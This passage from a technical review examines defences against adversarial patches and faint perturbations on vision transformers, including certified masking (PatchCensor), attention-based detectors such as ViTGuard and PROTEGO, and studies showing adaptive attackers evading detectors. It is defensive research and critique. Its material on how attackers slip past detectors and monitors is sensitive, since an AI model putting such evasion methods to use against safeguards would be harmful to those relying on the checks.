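| Road signs with a flower | 85.0% | 13.1% |

Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to that network's coarse heat map, which came from a 12-by-12 grid. Its regions probably included parts of the image unrelated to the attack. The method did much better on a face-recognition network with a 16-by-16 grid, where it detected over 99% of attacks and flagged under 1% of clean images. A typical vision transformer's attention map is 14 by 14, between those two sizes, so its coarseness could also be a problem.

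The pasting step also makes SentiNet less dependent on a faithful map. If the map highlights a harmless object, pasting that object onto other images should have little effect, and SentiNet will not raise a false alarm. But if the map misses the patch, the pasting step tests the wrong region and the attack goes undetected.

SentiNet has other limits. Chou and colleagues designed it for patches that work on many images, so it could miss a patch built for one photograph if that patch has no effect on the 100 test images. The patch in the main test was about 12 times larger than the 2% patches common in later work. SentiNet also rejects attacked images without recovering the correct answer. It would add about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for segmentation, assuming a faster final step than the one Chou and colleagues ran.

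### Limiting a token inside the attention layer

A defender can also change how the transformer computes attention, without drawing a map or editing the image. Norman Mu and David Wagner proposed robust self-attention, which limits how much outlying tokens can influence an attention layer. Ordinary attention has no such limit because its output is a weighted average, which a single extreme value can shift by any amount.

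Suppose five tokens have the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100, where the last belongs to the patch. With equal weights, the average is 21.6. If the layer leaves out the value farthest from the median, the average falls to 2. But the layer has to identify the outlier without using the attention weights. If the patch token has 0.8 of the weight and the others have 0.05 each, the average is 80.4, and even the weighted median is 100, because the patch token has more than half the weight. The ordinary median, which counts every token once, is still 2.

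This approach could help against patches that work mainly through the values and don't show up on an attention map, since a limit on outlying tokens applies even if the patch's weight is modest. But it may also suppress the one token that matters, such as the bird in the nine-square example, which is an outlier among eight squares of sky.

Liu and colleagues found that attention-based patches are active in only a few layers, and used that finding to develop a defence that correctly detects more than 95% of adversarial patches. Sun and colleagues describe what seems to be the same defence, named ARMRO, which replaces the detected patches with the average of the input.

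The usefulness of a 95% detection rate depends on how often the detector also marks harmless squares. If each of the 196 squares in a clean image had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly marked, about 86% of clean images would lose at least one square. Losing a piece of background wouldn't change how most photographs are classified, but losing a square that covers a small bird might. A false positive rate that looks very low per square can therefore still cause a lot of unnecessary masking, and the drop in accuracy on clean images is a better measure of the harm.

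### Finding the patch without attention weights

*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) finds suspicious tokens inside a vision transformer without reading its attention weights. It tests the tokens before the first attention layer, after the network has turned each square of the image into a vector and added information about its position. Its results therefore don't show whether attention maps are good at locating adversarial patches.

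STRAP-ViT applies a softmax to each token's vector and compares the result with the average for the same position in a set of clean images. Its score is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two. For example, if a two-entry vector gives (0.9, 0.1) after the softmax and the clean average is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is about 0.10 and the score is about 0.32, out of a maximum of about 0.83.

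The defence then changes the two to eight highest-scoring tokens. For each, it randomly picks one or more of three operations and applies them in random order. One limits the length of the token's vector, another shrinks and shifts it, and the third puts it through a softmax. This gives 15 possible sequences, and the randomness is meant to stop an attacker from preparing a patch that still works after one known operation. All the tokens then go through the rest of the network as usual, with no retraining.

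The table shows the accuracy of a base-size vision transformer on ImageNet with patches of 40 by 40 pixels, about 3% of the image. Each row below the first is for a different published method of making a patch.

| | No defence | STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial Patch | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| LAVAN | 7.4% | 79.2% |
| GDPA | 31.9% | 77.2% |

If these figures are right, the defence lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on clean images and raises it by 75.2 points on images with the first type of patch. It therefore prevents more mistakes than it causes once more than about one image in 190 carries such a patch. It might be worthwhile even below that rate, since a mistake chosen by an attacker can do more damage than a random one.

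However, some of the paper's results contain errors. The figures for two, three and four patches per image, supposedly from an attack called RP2, are all identical to those for single GDPA patches of three sizes. One accuracy is given as 100.3%. With another network, DINOv2, the defence apparently raises accuracy on clean images from 83.8% to 86.0%, which is odd because the defence destroys information. These problems don't directly affect the single-patch results in the table, but they are a reason to wait for an independent test.

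The number of altered tokens is also puzzling, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that these tokens should cover at least half of the patch. Each token in this network covers a square of 256 pixels, so the four tokens specified for that test could cover at most 1,024 of the 3,200 pixels in two 40 by 40 patches, or 32%. Either the defence altered more tokens than the paper indicates, or these patches stop working when less than half of their area changes.

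Other methods look for the patch in the image itself. Jedi searches for areas of high local entropy, where pixel values vary unpredictably, and fills them in with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images. ODDR divides the image into segments and smooths those whose features differ statistically from the others. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to locate the patch and restore what it covered. None of these methods requires attention weights, so a defender can also use them with convolutional networks.

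Defences that don't use attention can also find a patch that looks like a square of coloured noise, and they work quite well. Against one such patch, the 40-by-40 Adversarial Patch, the STRAP-ViT paper reports an accuracy of 70.6% with Jedi and 74.3% with ODDR, compared with 78.8% with STRAP-ViT.

Attention should be more useful for a patch that looks ordinary. An attacker might make a patch resemble a flower or a printed logo, so that its pixel statistics are normal, and it could still take half the attention weight in an early layer. The attention map would then add information beyond the pixels, because it also depends on how this particular network responds to them. A noisy patch that works through the value vectors may be easy to detect with Jedi but invisible on the map, so a defender could reasonably use both signals. The STRAP-ViT comparison doesn't include a method that locates patches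 from attention weights, so it can't show how much attention would add.

### Hiding every possible position

All of these methods can misidentify the patch's location. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) avoids having to find the patch by hiding each position it could occupy, one at a time, and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* discusses an earlier version of the method, called PatchVeto.

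For each run, the defender chooses a block of squares and prevents all other tokens from attending to them in every attention layer. Their attention weights are then exactly 0, as with the causal mask in a language model, so nothing in those squares can reach the class token. A very small weight wouldn't be enough, because a large value vector can make up for it. The mask has to apply from the first layer, before other tokens take in information from the patch.

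Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with an image of 30 by 30 pixels, which the network cuts into nine squares of 10 by 10. If the attacker's patch is at most 5 by 5 pixels, it always fits within a 2-by-2 block of squares. A 3-by-3 grid contains four such blocks, so four masks, one for each block, cover every possible position of the patch. The defender runs the classifier once without a mask and once with each of the four. If all five answers match, the system verifies the answer. Otherwise it raises a warning.

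Now take a clean photograph x that passes this test, and let x′ be the same photograph with a patch. Write f(x) for the answer without a mask and fⱼ(x) for the answer with mask j. One of the masks, say mask j, completely hides the patch. Everything outside the patch is the same in both images, so the network's answer with this mask is the same too, and fⱼ(x′) = fⱼ(x). If the attacked photograph also passes the test, all of its answers agree, including the one without a mask. Therefore

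f(x′) = fⱼ(x′) = fⱼ(x) = f(x)

The first step holds because x′ passed the test, the second because mask j hides the patch, and the third because x passed. So the patch either triggers a warning or leaves the answer unchanged. If the dog in the earlier example fills most of the picture, all five answers for the clean photograph may be "dog". The attacker can make the unmasked answer "toaster", but one masked answer will still be "dog", and the disagreement triggers a warning.

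The proof holds however the attacker made the patch, so it also covers attackers who know the defence. The defence uses attention only as a convenient place to delete squares. The proof doesn't use the attention map, so it holds whether or not the map is faithful.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee applies only if the clean photograph would have passed. Here, all four masks hide the middle square, where the bird is, so the network outputs "kite" for every masked version and "bird" for the unmasked photograph. The clean photograph therefore sets off a false alarm. An attacker can also add a patch that changes the unmasked answer to "kite" without changing the masked answers. All five answers then agree, and the system accepts a wrong answer as verified.

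An attacker can also trigger a warning deliberately by changing just one of the answers. This may be acceptable in a car where the driver can take over, the kind of use Huang and colleagues have in mind, but it would be a serious weakness in a system with no fallback.

The defender must also know the maximum size of the patch. The shape matters less, provided the patch fits inside the mask. A square patch of 32 by 32 pixels has the same area as a strip of 8 by 128. If the image is divided into 16-pixel squares, the square patch touches at most a 3-by-3 block of them, but the strip can touch nine in a row, so a square mask designed for the square patch would not cover the strip.

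The proof assumes a single patch as well. If there were two patches in different parts of the image, a mask that hid one could leave the other visible. To cover two 32-by-32 patches in an ordinary 14-by-14 grid, a defender would have to test pairs of masks, and the number of runs would rise from about 150 to more than 10,000. The guarantee also depends on each token containing only its own square when it enters the first attention layer. In a network that starts with overlapping convolutions, pixels from the patch could affect neighbouring tokens that the mask leaves visible.

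### The price in accuracy and computation

A patch W pixels wide can touch at most N = ⌈W/P⌉ + 1 squares in a row, where P is the width of a square in pixels and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The mask must therefore be N by N squares, and a grid of n by n squares needs (n − N + 1)² masks. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, N is 3 and the defender needs 12² = 144 masks, plus the run without a mask. The table shows the results for a base-size vision transformer on ImageNet, with no extra training and an ordinary accuracy of 81.8%.

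| Largest patch, share of image | Size of mask in squares | Number of masks | Clean images verified | Clean images verified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 × 2 | 169 | 80.3% | 72.0% |
| 2.0% | 3 × 3 | 144 | 73.5% | 67.2% |
| 8.2% | 5 × 5 | 100 | 60.4% | 56.4% |
| 25.0% | 8 × 8 | 49 | 39.1% | 37.1% |

The last column is the certified accuracy, the share of images for which the system gives the right answer and no patch of that size can produce a different verified answer. For 2% patches, the system gives a false warning on 26.5% of clean images. On another 6.3%, all the answers agree on the wrong class. Huang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 81.8%, but that includes correct answers that came with a warning. A user who discards every image with a warning gets an answer for only 73.5% of clean images, although 91% of those answers are correct.

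Older certified methods try to give the right answer even when a patch is present, which is harder. Many classify small pieces of the image separately and take a vote, so that one patch can influence only a few votes, but the pieces often contain too little information. The best of these methods in Huang and colleagues' comparison had a certified accuracy of 22.9% and a clean accuracy of 45.2% on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues also shrank the photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, from 32 to 20 pixels across and padded the rest of the frame. Two voting methods fell from over 50% certified accuracy to 10.8% and 1.0%. PatchCensor did better, falling from 88.9% to 66.6%, because each of its runs still includes most of the image.

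*PatchCleanser* (2021) recovers the right answer with two rounds of masking and works with any image classifier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list its accuracy as 62.1% for patches of 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 78.8% for their own method. The 62.1% is guaranteed against every patch of that size, whereas they measured the 78.8% against one particular attack, and a stronger attack could reduce that figure. *CertMask* (2025) continues this work with masks chosen for theoretically optimal coverage.

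Masking also works with other classifiers, so Huang and colleagues tested whether a transformer has any advantage by using the same mask positions on a ResNet-50 with nearly the same clean accuracy. For 2% patches on ImageNet, the ResNet's certified accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 67.2% for the transformer. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet reached 68.5% and the transformer 90.1%. It narrowed after they trained both networks further on images with missing blocks, which raised the ResNet to 86.8% and the transformer to 92.8%. For patches covering 18% of the image or more, the retrained ResNet was better. Much of the transformer's advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from its ability to cope with missing blocks without special training.

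The method needs much more computation than a single run of the classifier, but much less than an earlier method, Minority Reports, which moves its mask one pixel at a time and would need more than 36,000 runs for a 32-pixel patch. Larger squares reduce the work further. To cover a patch 47 pixels wide, a network with 16-pixel squares needs 121 masks that each hide 8% of the image, while one with 32-pixel squares needs 25 that each hide 18%. Bigger networks aren't necessarily more accurate. Among three vision transformers with 22, 87 and 304 million parameters, the smallest had the highest certified accuracy and was also the fastest.

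Traffic signs, one of the most common examples in work on patches, were difficult. On a German dataset, the transformer classified 97.4% of clean signs correctly, but its certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image was only 40.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the sign fills most of each picture, so a mask is likely to hide part of it. Further training on images with missing blocks raised certified accuracy to 70.3% in one of their tables and 83.7% in another.

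## Can attention maps reveal a faint change spread over a whole image?

When a faint change covers the whole image, a defender has no region to remove and the classifier has no intact part to use. A bright area on a saliency map also doesn't help much. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, used small changes to push a network's answer towards another class, and these changes often fell outside the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted.

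A detector can compare attention maps instead, but it needs a substitute for the missing clean original. Some researchers build one from the suspicious image itself. Others train a classifier on many clean and attacked images.

### Rebuilding the image to get a second map

ViTGuard, the detector that Sun and colleagues built, takes the first approach. It uses a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns to fill in missing squares of an image from the squares it can see. The researchers trained it only on clean images, so it tends to fill the gaps with what a clean image would contain. For each image, the detector then does the following:

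1. It hides a random half of the squares.
2. The autoencoder predicts the hidden squares, and the detector puts these predictions into the image in place of the originals.
3. The classifier processes both the original image x and the rebuilt image x′. For each, the detector computes attention rollout up to a chosen layer and takes the class token's row, a(x) or a(x′).
4. It computes the Euclidean distance between the two rows, d = ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖₂.
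5. It flags the image if d is above a threshold.

Suppose an image has four squares. For a clean image, the two rows might be (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.28, 0.21, 0.11), which gives a distance of about 0.02. For an attacked image, they might be (0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15), with a distance of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.05 would pass the clean image and flag the attacked one.

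The rebuilt image still contains half of the attacker's change. A second pass that hides the other half would remove the rest, but on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, adding it raised the better detector's AUROC by at most 0.007. Sun and colleagues therefore used one pass for faint attacks. They used two for patches, because a single pass could easily miss the few squares that matter. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect would need two passes every time. Each pass takes 2.4 milliseconds, while the classifier takes 0.2.

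Detection also depends on which squares the detector hides. Against one attack, AUROC was 0.94 when it hid random squares but 0.75 when it hid the main object. An autoencoder given only the background can't rebuild the object well, so clean images probably change a lot too.

The second detector, ViTGuard-II, uses the same two images but compares the class token's state instead of its attention. Sun and colleagues also combined the detectors into one that flags an image if either does.

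Both detectors read from a layer that the researchers chose using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack that computes the gradient once and moves every pixel up or down by the same amount. For each dataset, they picked the layer where the attention detector had the highest AUROC against FGSM, then used that layer against all other attacks. They picked the last layer for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the second layer for Tiny-ImageNet. Choosing the layer therefore uses attacked images, although training the autoencoder does not.

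FGSM may also be a poor attack to use for choosing a layer. In the layer-by-layer test on Tiny-ImageNet, it gave similar results at every layer, so small differences decided the choice. Results for other attacks varied more between layers.

### What attention adds to the class token's state

Sun and colleagues tested seven faint attacks and two patch attacks, all of them oblivious in the main tests. They counted only attacks that changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so failed attacks don't inflate the results. The table shows AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet for a base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel squares. The last two columns show methods that use the same autoencoder but compare the pixels of the two images and the classifier's output probabilities, respectively.

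| Attack | Attention | Class-token state | Pixels | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (many small gradient steps) | 0.9954 | 0.9999 | 0.8994 | 0.8895 |
| CW (searches for a small change) | 0.9421 | 0.9892 | 0.6267 | 0.9460 |
| SGM (built on a ResNet-18) | 0.9085 | 0.9627 | 0.8763 | 0.7242 |
| TR (built on a small DeiT) | 0.9634 | 0.9934 | 0.9254 | 0.8432 |
| Patch-Fool (four squares) | 0.9941 | 0.7795 | 0.6678 | 0.8282 |

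Attention was a better signal than the pixels in every row, so the detector isn't just measuring how badly the autoencoder rebuilt the image. But the class token's state was a better signal than attention for all seven faint attacks on this network and collection. Attention was clearly better than the class token's state only on the patch attacks, which target attention directly.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attention detector did best on six of the seven faint attacks, though by small margins. Sun and colleagues suggest the reason is that attention patterns are simpler in smaller images. But they also read from the last layer on these two datasets and from the second layer on Tiny-ImageNet, which could explain the difference just as well.

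Attention did much worse on other transformers. On DeiT, AUROC for the four attacks tested was between 0.84 and 0.97 with attention and at least 0.99 with the class token's state. On CaiT, which adds the class token only in its later layers, AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.79 with attention and between 0.90 and 1.00 with the class token's state. Attention was the weaker signal on both networks even against Patch-Fool. A defender limited to one signal for faint attacks would therefore usually do better with the class token's state. Attention is useful as a second signal on a standard vision transformer, mainly against patches.

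Among the faint attacks, attention worked worst against CW on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, perhaps because CW's changes are small. Its average L₂ change on Tiny-ImageNet was 2.46. Spread evenly over the enlarged image's 150,528 colour values, this is about 1.6 of the 255 steps per value, if values run from 0 to 1. PGD could change each value by up to 15 steps. The high scores against PGD therefore don't conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that attention maps barely change under much weaker attacks.

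The images may also have made the task easier. The originals were 32 or 64 pixels wide, and Sun and colleagues enlarged them to 224. An enlarged photograph has little fine detail, so pixel-level noise stands out and missing squares are easier to rebuild. A detector that used only pixel statistics, and was trained on the same attack it was tested on, scored 0.976 against PGD on CIFAR-10 but 0.786 on the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet. ViTGuard did much better on Tiny-ImageNet, but full-size photographs would be a harder test.

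### How many attacks it catches

The next table gives the share of attacks on Tiny-ImageNet that the combined detector caught when the false positive rate was 1% or 5%.

| Attack | 16-pixel squares, 1% | 16-pixel squares, 5% | 32-pixel squares, 1% | 32-pixel squares, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| CW | 86.7% | 96.4% | 89.7% | 96.2% |
| TR | 88.2% | 98.9% | 50.7% | 87.4% |
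| SGM | 43.2% | 86.8% | 12.9% | 46.2% |

Against SGM, ViTGuard-II had an AUROC of 0.96, yet the combined detector missed more than half of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. If one image in 100 carried such an attack, the combined detector would raise about 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones per 10,000 images.

SGM and TR are black-box attacks, so the detector was often weaker against attackers who knew less about the network. Perhaps a change made for another network disturbs this network's internal states less, even when it fools this network. Near-perfect results against PGD therefore don't guarantee good results against black-box attacks.

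### Training a classifier on attacked images

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *PROTEGO*, trained a detector on examples of attacks, without using a rebuilt image. A single linear layer takes the class token's state from the transformer's output and uses a learned weighted sum of its entries to classify the input as "clean" or "attacked". The researchers used attention rollout only for illustrations, not in the detector, so the detector's results aren't evidence about attention weights. In their examples, a gradient-weighted version of rollout highlighted an eagle's head and beak in the clean photograph but the edges of the image after the attack.

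They tested it on ImageNet with five faint attacks and Patch-Fool. The three networks were DeiT-Tiny and two base-size vision transformers, one with 16-pixel patches and one with 32-pixel patches. The table shows AUROC.

| Attack | 16-pixel squares | 32-pixel squares | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.9976 | 0.9671 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.9971 | 1 |
| BIM | 0.9895 | 0.9245 | 0.9997 |
| CW | 0.9791 | 0.9552 | 0.9988 |
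| MIM | 0.9912 | 0.9812 | 0.9897 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.9942 | 0.9311 | 0.9502 |

The paper's abstract gives every score as above 0.95, but two in the middle column are lower. Four of the five faint attacks are closely related. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, PGD adds a random starting point, and MIM adds momentum, which steadies the direction of the steps.

Wu and colleagues compare their detector with LID, an older method that estimates how many dimensions are needed to describe the data around an image's internal features. Three of their LID scores for the network with 32-pixel squares (0.7468, 0.8902 and 0.631) are identical to those Sun and colleagues report for Tiny-ImageNet. The papers describe different image collections and sizes, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the comparison needs checking.

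The paper also describes the features unclearly. One formula subtracts the clean image's features from the attacked image's, and the researchers write that they use this subtraction. A defender who receives a single image can't do this. The detector would be usable if the subtraction only illustrates the difference or happens only in training, but the researchers don't make clear whether either is true.

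### Attacks that were absent from training

Wu and colleagues say their method can handle unseen attacks, but they report no test in which they trained it on some attacks and evaluated it on others. They concede that it transfers poorly between models. Better evidence comes from vision-language models.

In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) use real attention weights. They ask the model a question about the picture that is unrelated to the user's own, such as "Is there a clock?", and record how strongly the first word of the answer attends to each of 32 image tokens in every layer. They ask the same question each time so that differences in wording don't affect the results. They found that yes/no questions gave more regular patterns than other kinds. They then use a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two groups of examples, to separate clean images from attacked ones.

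They trained the detector on 5,000 clean images and versions of the same images with attacks that targeted the language model's output. It caught 96.5% of new images attacked this way and wrongly flagged 1% of clean images. Training included no attacks on the image encoder. When tested on those attacks, the detector caught 100% of the attacked images but wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the unfamiliar attack. But false alarms come from clean images, so their number can't depend on the attack if the classifier and the clean images are the same. Something else must have differed between the two tests. The perfect detection rate is still encouraging, though a detector that flags more images tends to catch more attacks.

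*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) compares *PIP* with a new method on another vision-language model and newer attacks. *PIP* did well when the training and test images came from the same collection, but it missed notably more attacks when they came from different collections, such as everyday photographs for training and medical images for testing. The new method, which looks for unusual features in the model's internal states, kept both precision and recall above 90% in most of these cross-collection tests.

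The same researchers trained detectors on an older attack and tested them on two newer ones. One simple detector compared the model's internal state for an image with its average states for clean and attacked images. It caught almost none of the new attacks on one set of photographs. The researchers' own method also did much worse when it used the layer that passes image information to the language model, but it still did well when it used the first layer of the image encoder. Protego relies on internal states too, so its high scores on familiar attacks are weak evidence that it can detect unfamiliar ones. ViTGuard has less of this problem because it learns mainly from clean images. Neither Protego nor ViTGuard seems to have been independently replicated.

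### Earlier attempts with learned attention

In *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017) assumed, contrary to ViTGuard, that an attack would change the classifier's prediction but leave its attention mask nearly the same. A separate network learned the mask by adding noise to parts of an image and measuring how much the classifier's error grew, so the mask contained no attention weights. A second classifier predicted the object's class from the mask alone, and the detector flagged the image if the two predictions differed. For example, it would flag an attacked picture of a horse if the first classifier labelled the picture "ship" but the second still labelled the mask "horse".

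On CIFAR-10, between 86% and 99.7% of attacked images kept the class suggested by their mask, depending on the attack. The detector caught 86% to 96% of attacks on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, but it also flagged about 39% of clean images. The second classifier was right for only 60% of the masks, so it often disagreed with a correct answer. The detection rates are also less impressive given that a random guess among ten classes would disagree with the classifier 90% of the time.

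When Nguyen and colleagues kept only images whose clean masks gave the right class, detection was perfect, with no false alarms. This result is almost automatic if the masks don't change, because a successful attack then has to produce a disagreement. A defender can't select images this way without knowing the right answers.

In *Learn To Pay Attention*, Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018) added a trained attention module to a convolutional network, hoping to make it harder to fool. The network had to classify from the attention-weighted features alone. They attacked it with FGSM on photographs of birds. With the smallest perturbation, attention lowered the fooling rate from 58.6% to 53.8%. At four times that size, the rates were practically equal, and at 16 times, the network with attention was fooled slightly more often (97.6% compared with 96.5%).

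Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, had more success with a network that processes an image in several glances and is trained on attacked images. They report that attention significantly improved robustness on ImageNet, and that more glances improved it further. Some of the attacks that still succeeded contained large structures that a person could recognise, unlike the faint, shapeless changes that ViTGuard has to detect, and worked by drawing attention away from the main object.

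### A mismatch without a location

Newer detectors look for other kinds of mismatch, and few of them use attention weights. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) rebuilds the states of earlier layers from the last one and checks whether they match the originals. On a base-size vision transformer, this method beat LID on all three attacks on CIFAR-10 and on two of three on CIFAR-100. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses a separate model to compare an image with a fixed set of text prompts, so the defender needs no access to the classifier under attack.

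*DetectViT* (2026) uses attention to detect backdoors, where an attacker has tampered with the training so that a hidden trigger changes the network's answer. Some of these triggers are patterns blended into the image. The method compares attention heads with one another, partly by how much the spread of their attention varies, so it doesn't need a rebuilt image. Its results don't cover ordinary faint attacks on an untampered network.

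None of the detectors for faint attacks shows where the image changed. Plotting the difference between ViTGuard's two attention maps would show where attention changed, which may not be where the image did. In the four-square example, the attacked image's weights differ from the rebuilt image's by 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, but an attacker who changed all four squares equally could produce the same differences. The differences also depend on which squares the detector happened to hide, and because the weights sum to 1, a drop on one square raises the weights elsewhere even if nothing changed there. *PIP*'s 32 image tokens don't correspond to squares, since each can hold information from the whole image.

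After an alarm, the defender therefore has no region to cut out. ViTGuard rejects the whole image. The 2017 detector could replace the model's answer with the class predicted from the mask, but that class would often be wrong because accuracy on the masks is 60%.

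## Can attackers who know an image detector get past it?

An attacker who knows about a detector needs a single change to the image that fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score in the normal range. Whether such a change exists depends on how far these two aims conflict.

Suppose a clean image is the point (0, 0), and the attacker can change its two numbers, a and b. The classifier misclassifies the image once a reaches 1, and the detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.5. With no detector, the smallest successful change is (1, 0), which has length 1. The table shows the smallest successful change that avoids an alarm for each of three detectors.

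| Detector's score | Smallest undetected change | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a + b | (1, −0.5) | 1.12 |
| Size of a + 0.1b | (1, −5) | 5.10 |
| Size of a | None | – |

All three detectors give (1, 0) a score of 1 and flag it, so they would do equally well in a test with oblivious attacks. But an attacker who knows the detector can avoid the first one with a change only 12% longer. To avoid the second, the attacker needs a change five times as long, which people might notice. The attacker can't avoid the third, because its score is the same number the classifier uses.

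*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires the attacker to build an adaptive attack after the defender has completely specified the defence. If the defender modifies the defence, the attacker must take the new version into account. The paper also recommends trying many attacks and counting the best one for each image. If one attack succeeds on 20 of 100 images and another succeeds on 15 others, 35 images are vulnerable.

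### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Early detectors relied on the idea that attacked images differ from ordinary ones in ways an attacker can't avoid. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this idea on ten detectors from seven papers, considering attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know that a detector existed, and the second had all its parameters. The third knew the type of detector and how the defender had trained it, but had to train a copy on other data.

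Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than expected even against the first attacker, partly because the original tests had used weak attacks. For example, one detector, a small network that read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of stronger ones, and it wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

For the attacker with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner usually combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and attacked that. They used the average L₂ distance from the original image to measure how much larger the change had to be.

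| Detector | Images | Change with no detector | Change with detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "attacked" class | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network that examines the image | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Estimate of how typical the last hidden layer is | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

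The third detector is the closest to an attention-based one, because it also reads the classifier's internal computation. Attackers had to make changes a third larger to get past it, but the attacked images still looked identical to the originals. The fourth forced changes large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, however, it failed even against attackers who didn't know about it, rating the attacked image as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

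Keeping the parameters secret didn't help much either. An attacker who trained a copy of the first detector on different digits succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than those needed against an unprotected network.

One detector worked on the digits only because their creators had prepared the images in a way that left the pixels near the border almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks changed those pixels. On CIFAR-10, it found no difference between clean and attacked images. ViTGuard, which compares an image's attention map with that of a partly rebuilt copy, could have a similar problem, since its tests used small photographs enlarged to 224 pixels.

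By 2020, researchers often tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence, before publishing them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences that had been tested this way, all from three leading machine learning conferences. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so they conclude that researchers can't automate adaptive attacks and have to tailor each one to the defence. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, because the attack may have been poorly designed.

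### Why a robust detector would be surprising

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time doesn't matter, detection is as hard as classification, up to a factor of two in the size of the attack. Detection looks easier because the defender only has to notice that something is wrong.

His proof concerns a system that either names a class or rejects the image. For a given clean image, the system is robust at distance ε if it classifies that image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. From this system one can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2. It works in two steps:

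1. Run the system on the suspicious image. If the system accepts the image, use the class it names.
2. If the system rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and use that image's class.

Let x be the clean image, x̂ the attacked one, and x′ the image found in the search. The search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The answer is also correct, because

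d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

and within ε of x the system accepts only images that it classifies correctly. For example, if ε is 2, the clean image is at 0 on a line and the attacker moves it to 0.9, then the search covers −0.1 to 1.9. Any image that the system accepts in this range is less than 2 from the original and gets the right class.

The argument is weakest at its second step, because searching all nearby images isn't feasible when the detector is a neural network. Nobody can use this classifier in practice, so the proof doesn't rule out good detectors. It makes good detectors surprising only if unlimited computation during classification wouldn't make robust classification much easier. Tramèr says he doesn't know, but he thinks it probably wouldn't, since a lack of training data seems to limit current robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.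 His construction needs no more data than the detector did.

Tramèr used the result to check the claims for 14 published detectors. A system's robust accuracy is at least 100% minus the sum of its error rate on clean images, its false positive rate and its false negative rate. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the claimed robust accuracy was 75% at an L₂ distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best real one reached 30%. Tramèr says the main reason for such high claims is that most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

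The same check applies to Sun and colleagues' results for ViTGuard. On CIFAR-10, their classifier with 16-pixel squares got 4.6% of clean images wrong. At a 5% false positive rate, the combined detector missed at most 1.2% of the images from any tested attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.03. If these attacks were the worst possible, the robust accuracy would be at least 89%, which would imply that a classifier exists with the same accuracy against changes of up to 0.015, or about 4 of the 255 brightness steps. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% at that distance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that classifier used no extra training data, whereas Sun and colleagues' network had first trained on a much larger collection. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat the results against oblivious attacks as a worst case.

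Tramèr's result extends to detectors that use randomness, but not directly to adversarial patches. The proof only works with a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and patch size doesn't. Suppose one patch changes the top left square of an image and another changes the bottom right square. Each patch covers one square, but the smallest single patch that could make both changes covers the entire image.

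### Keeping the attention map ordinary

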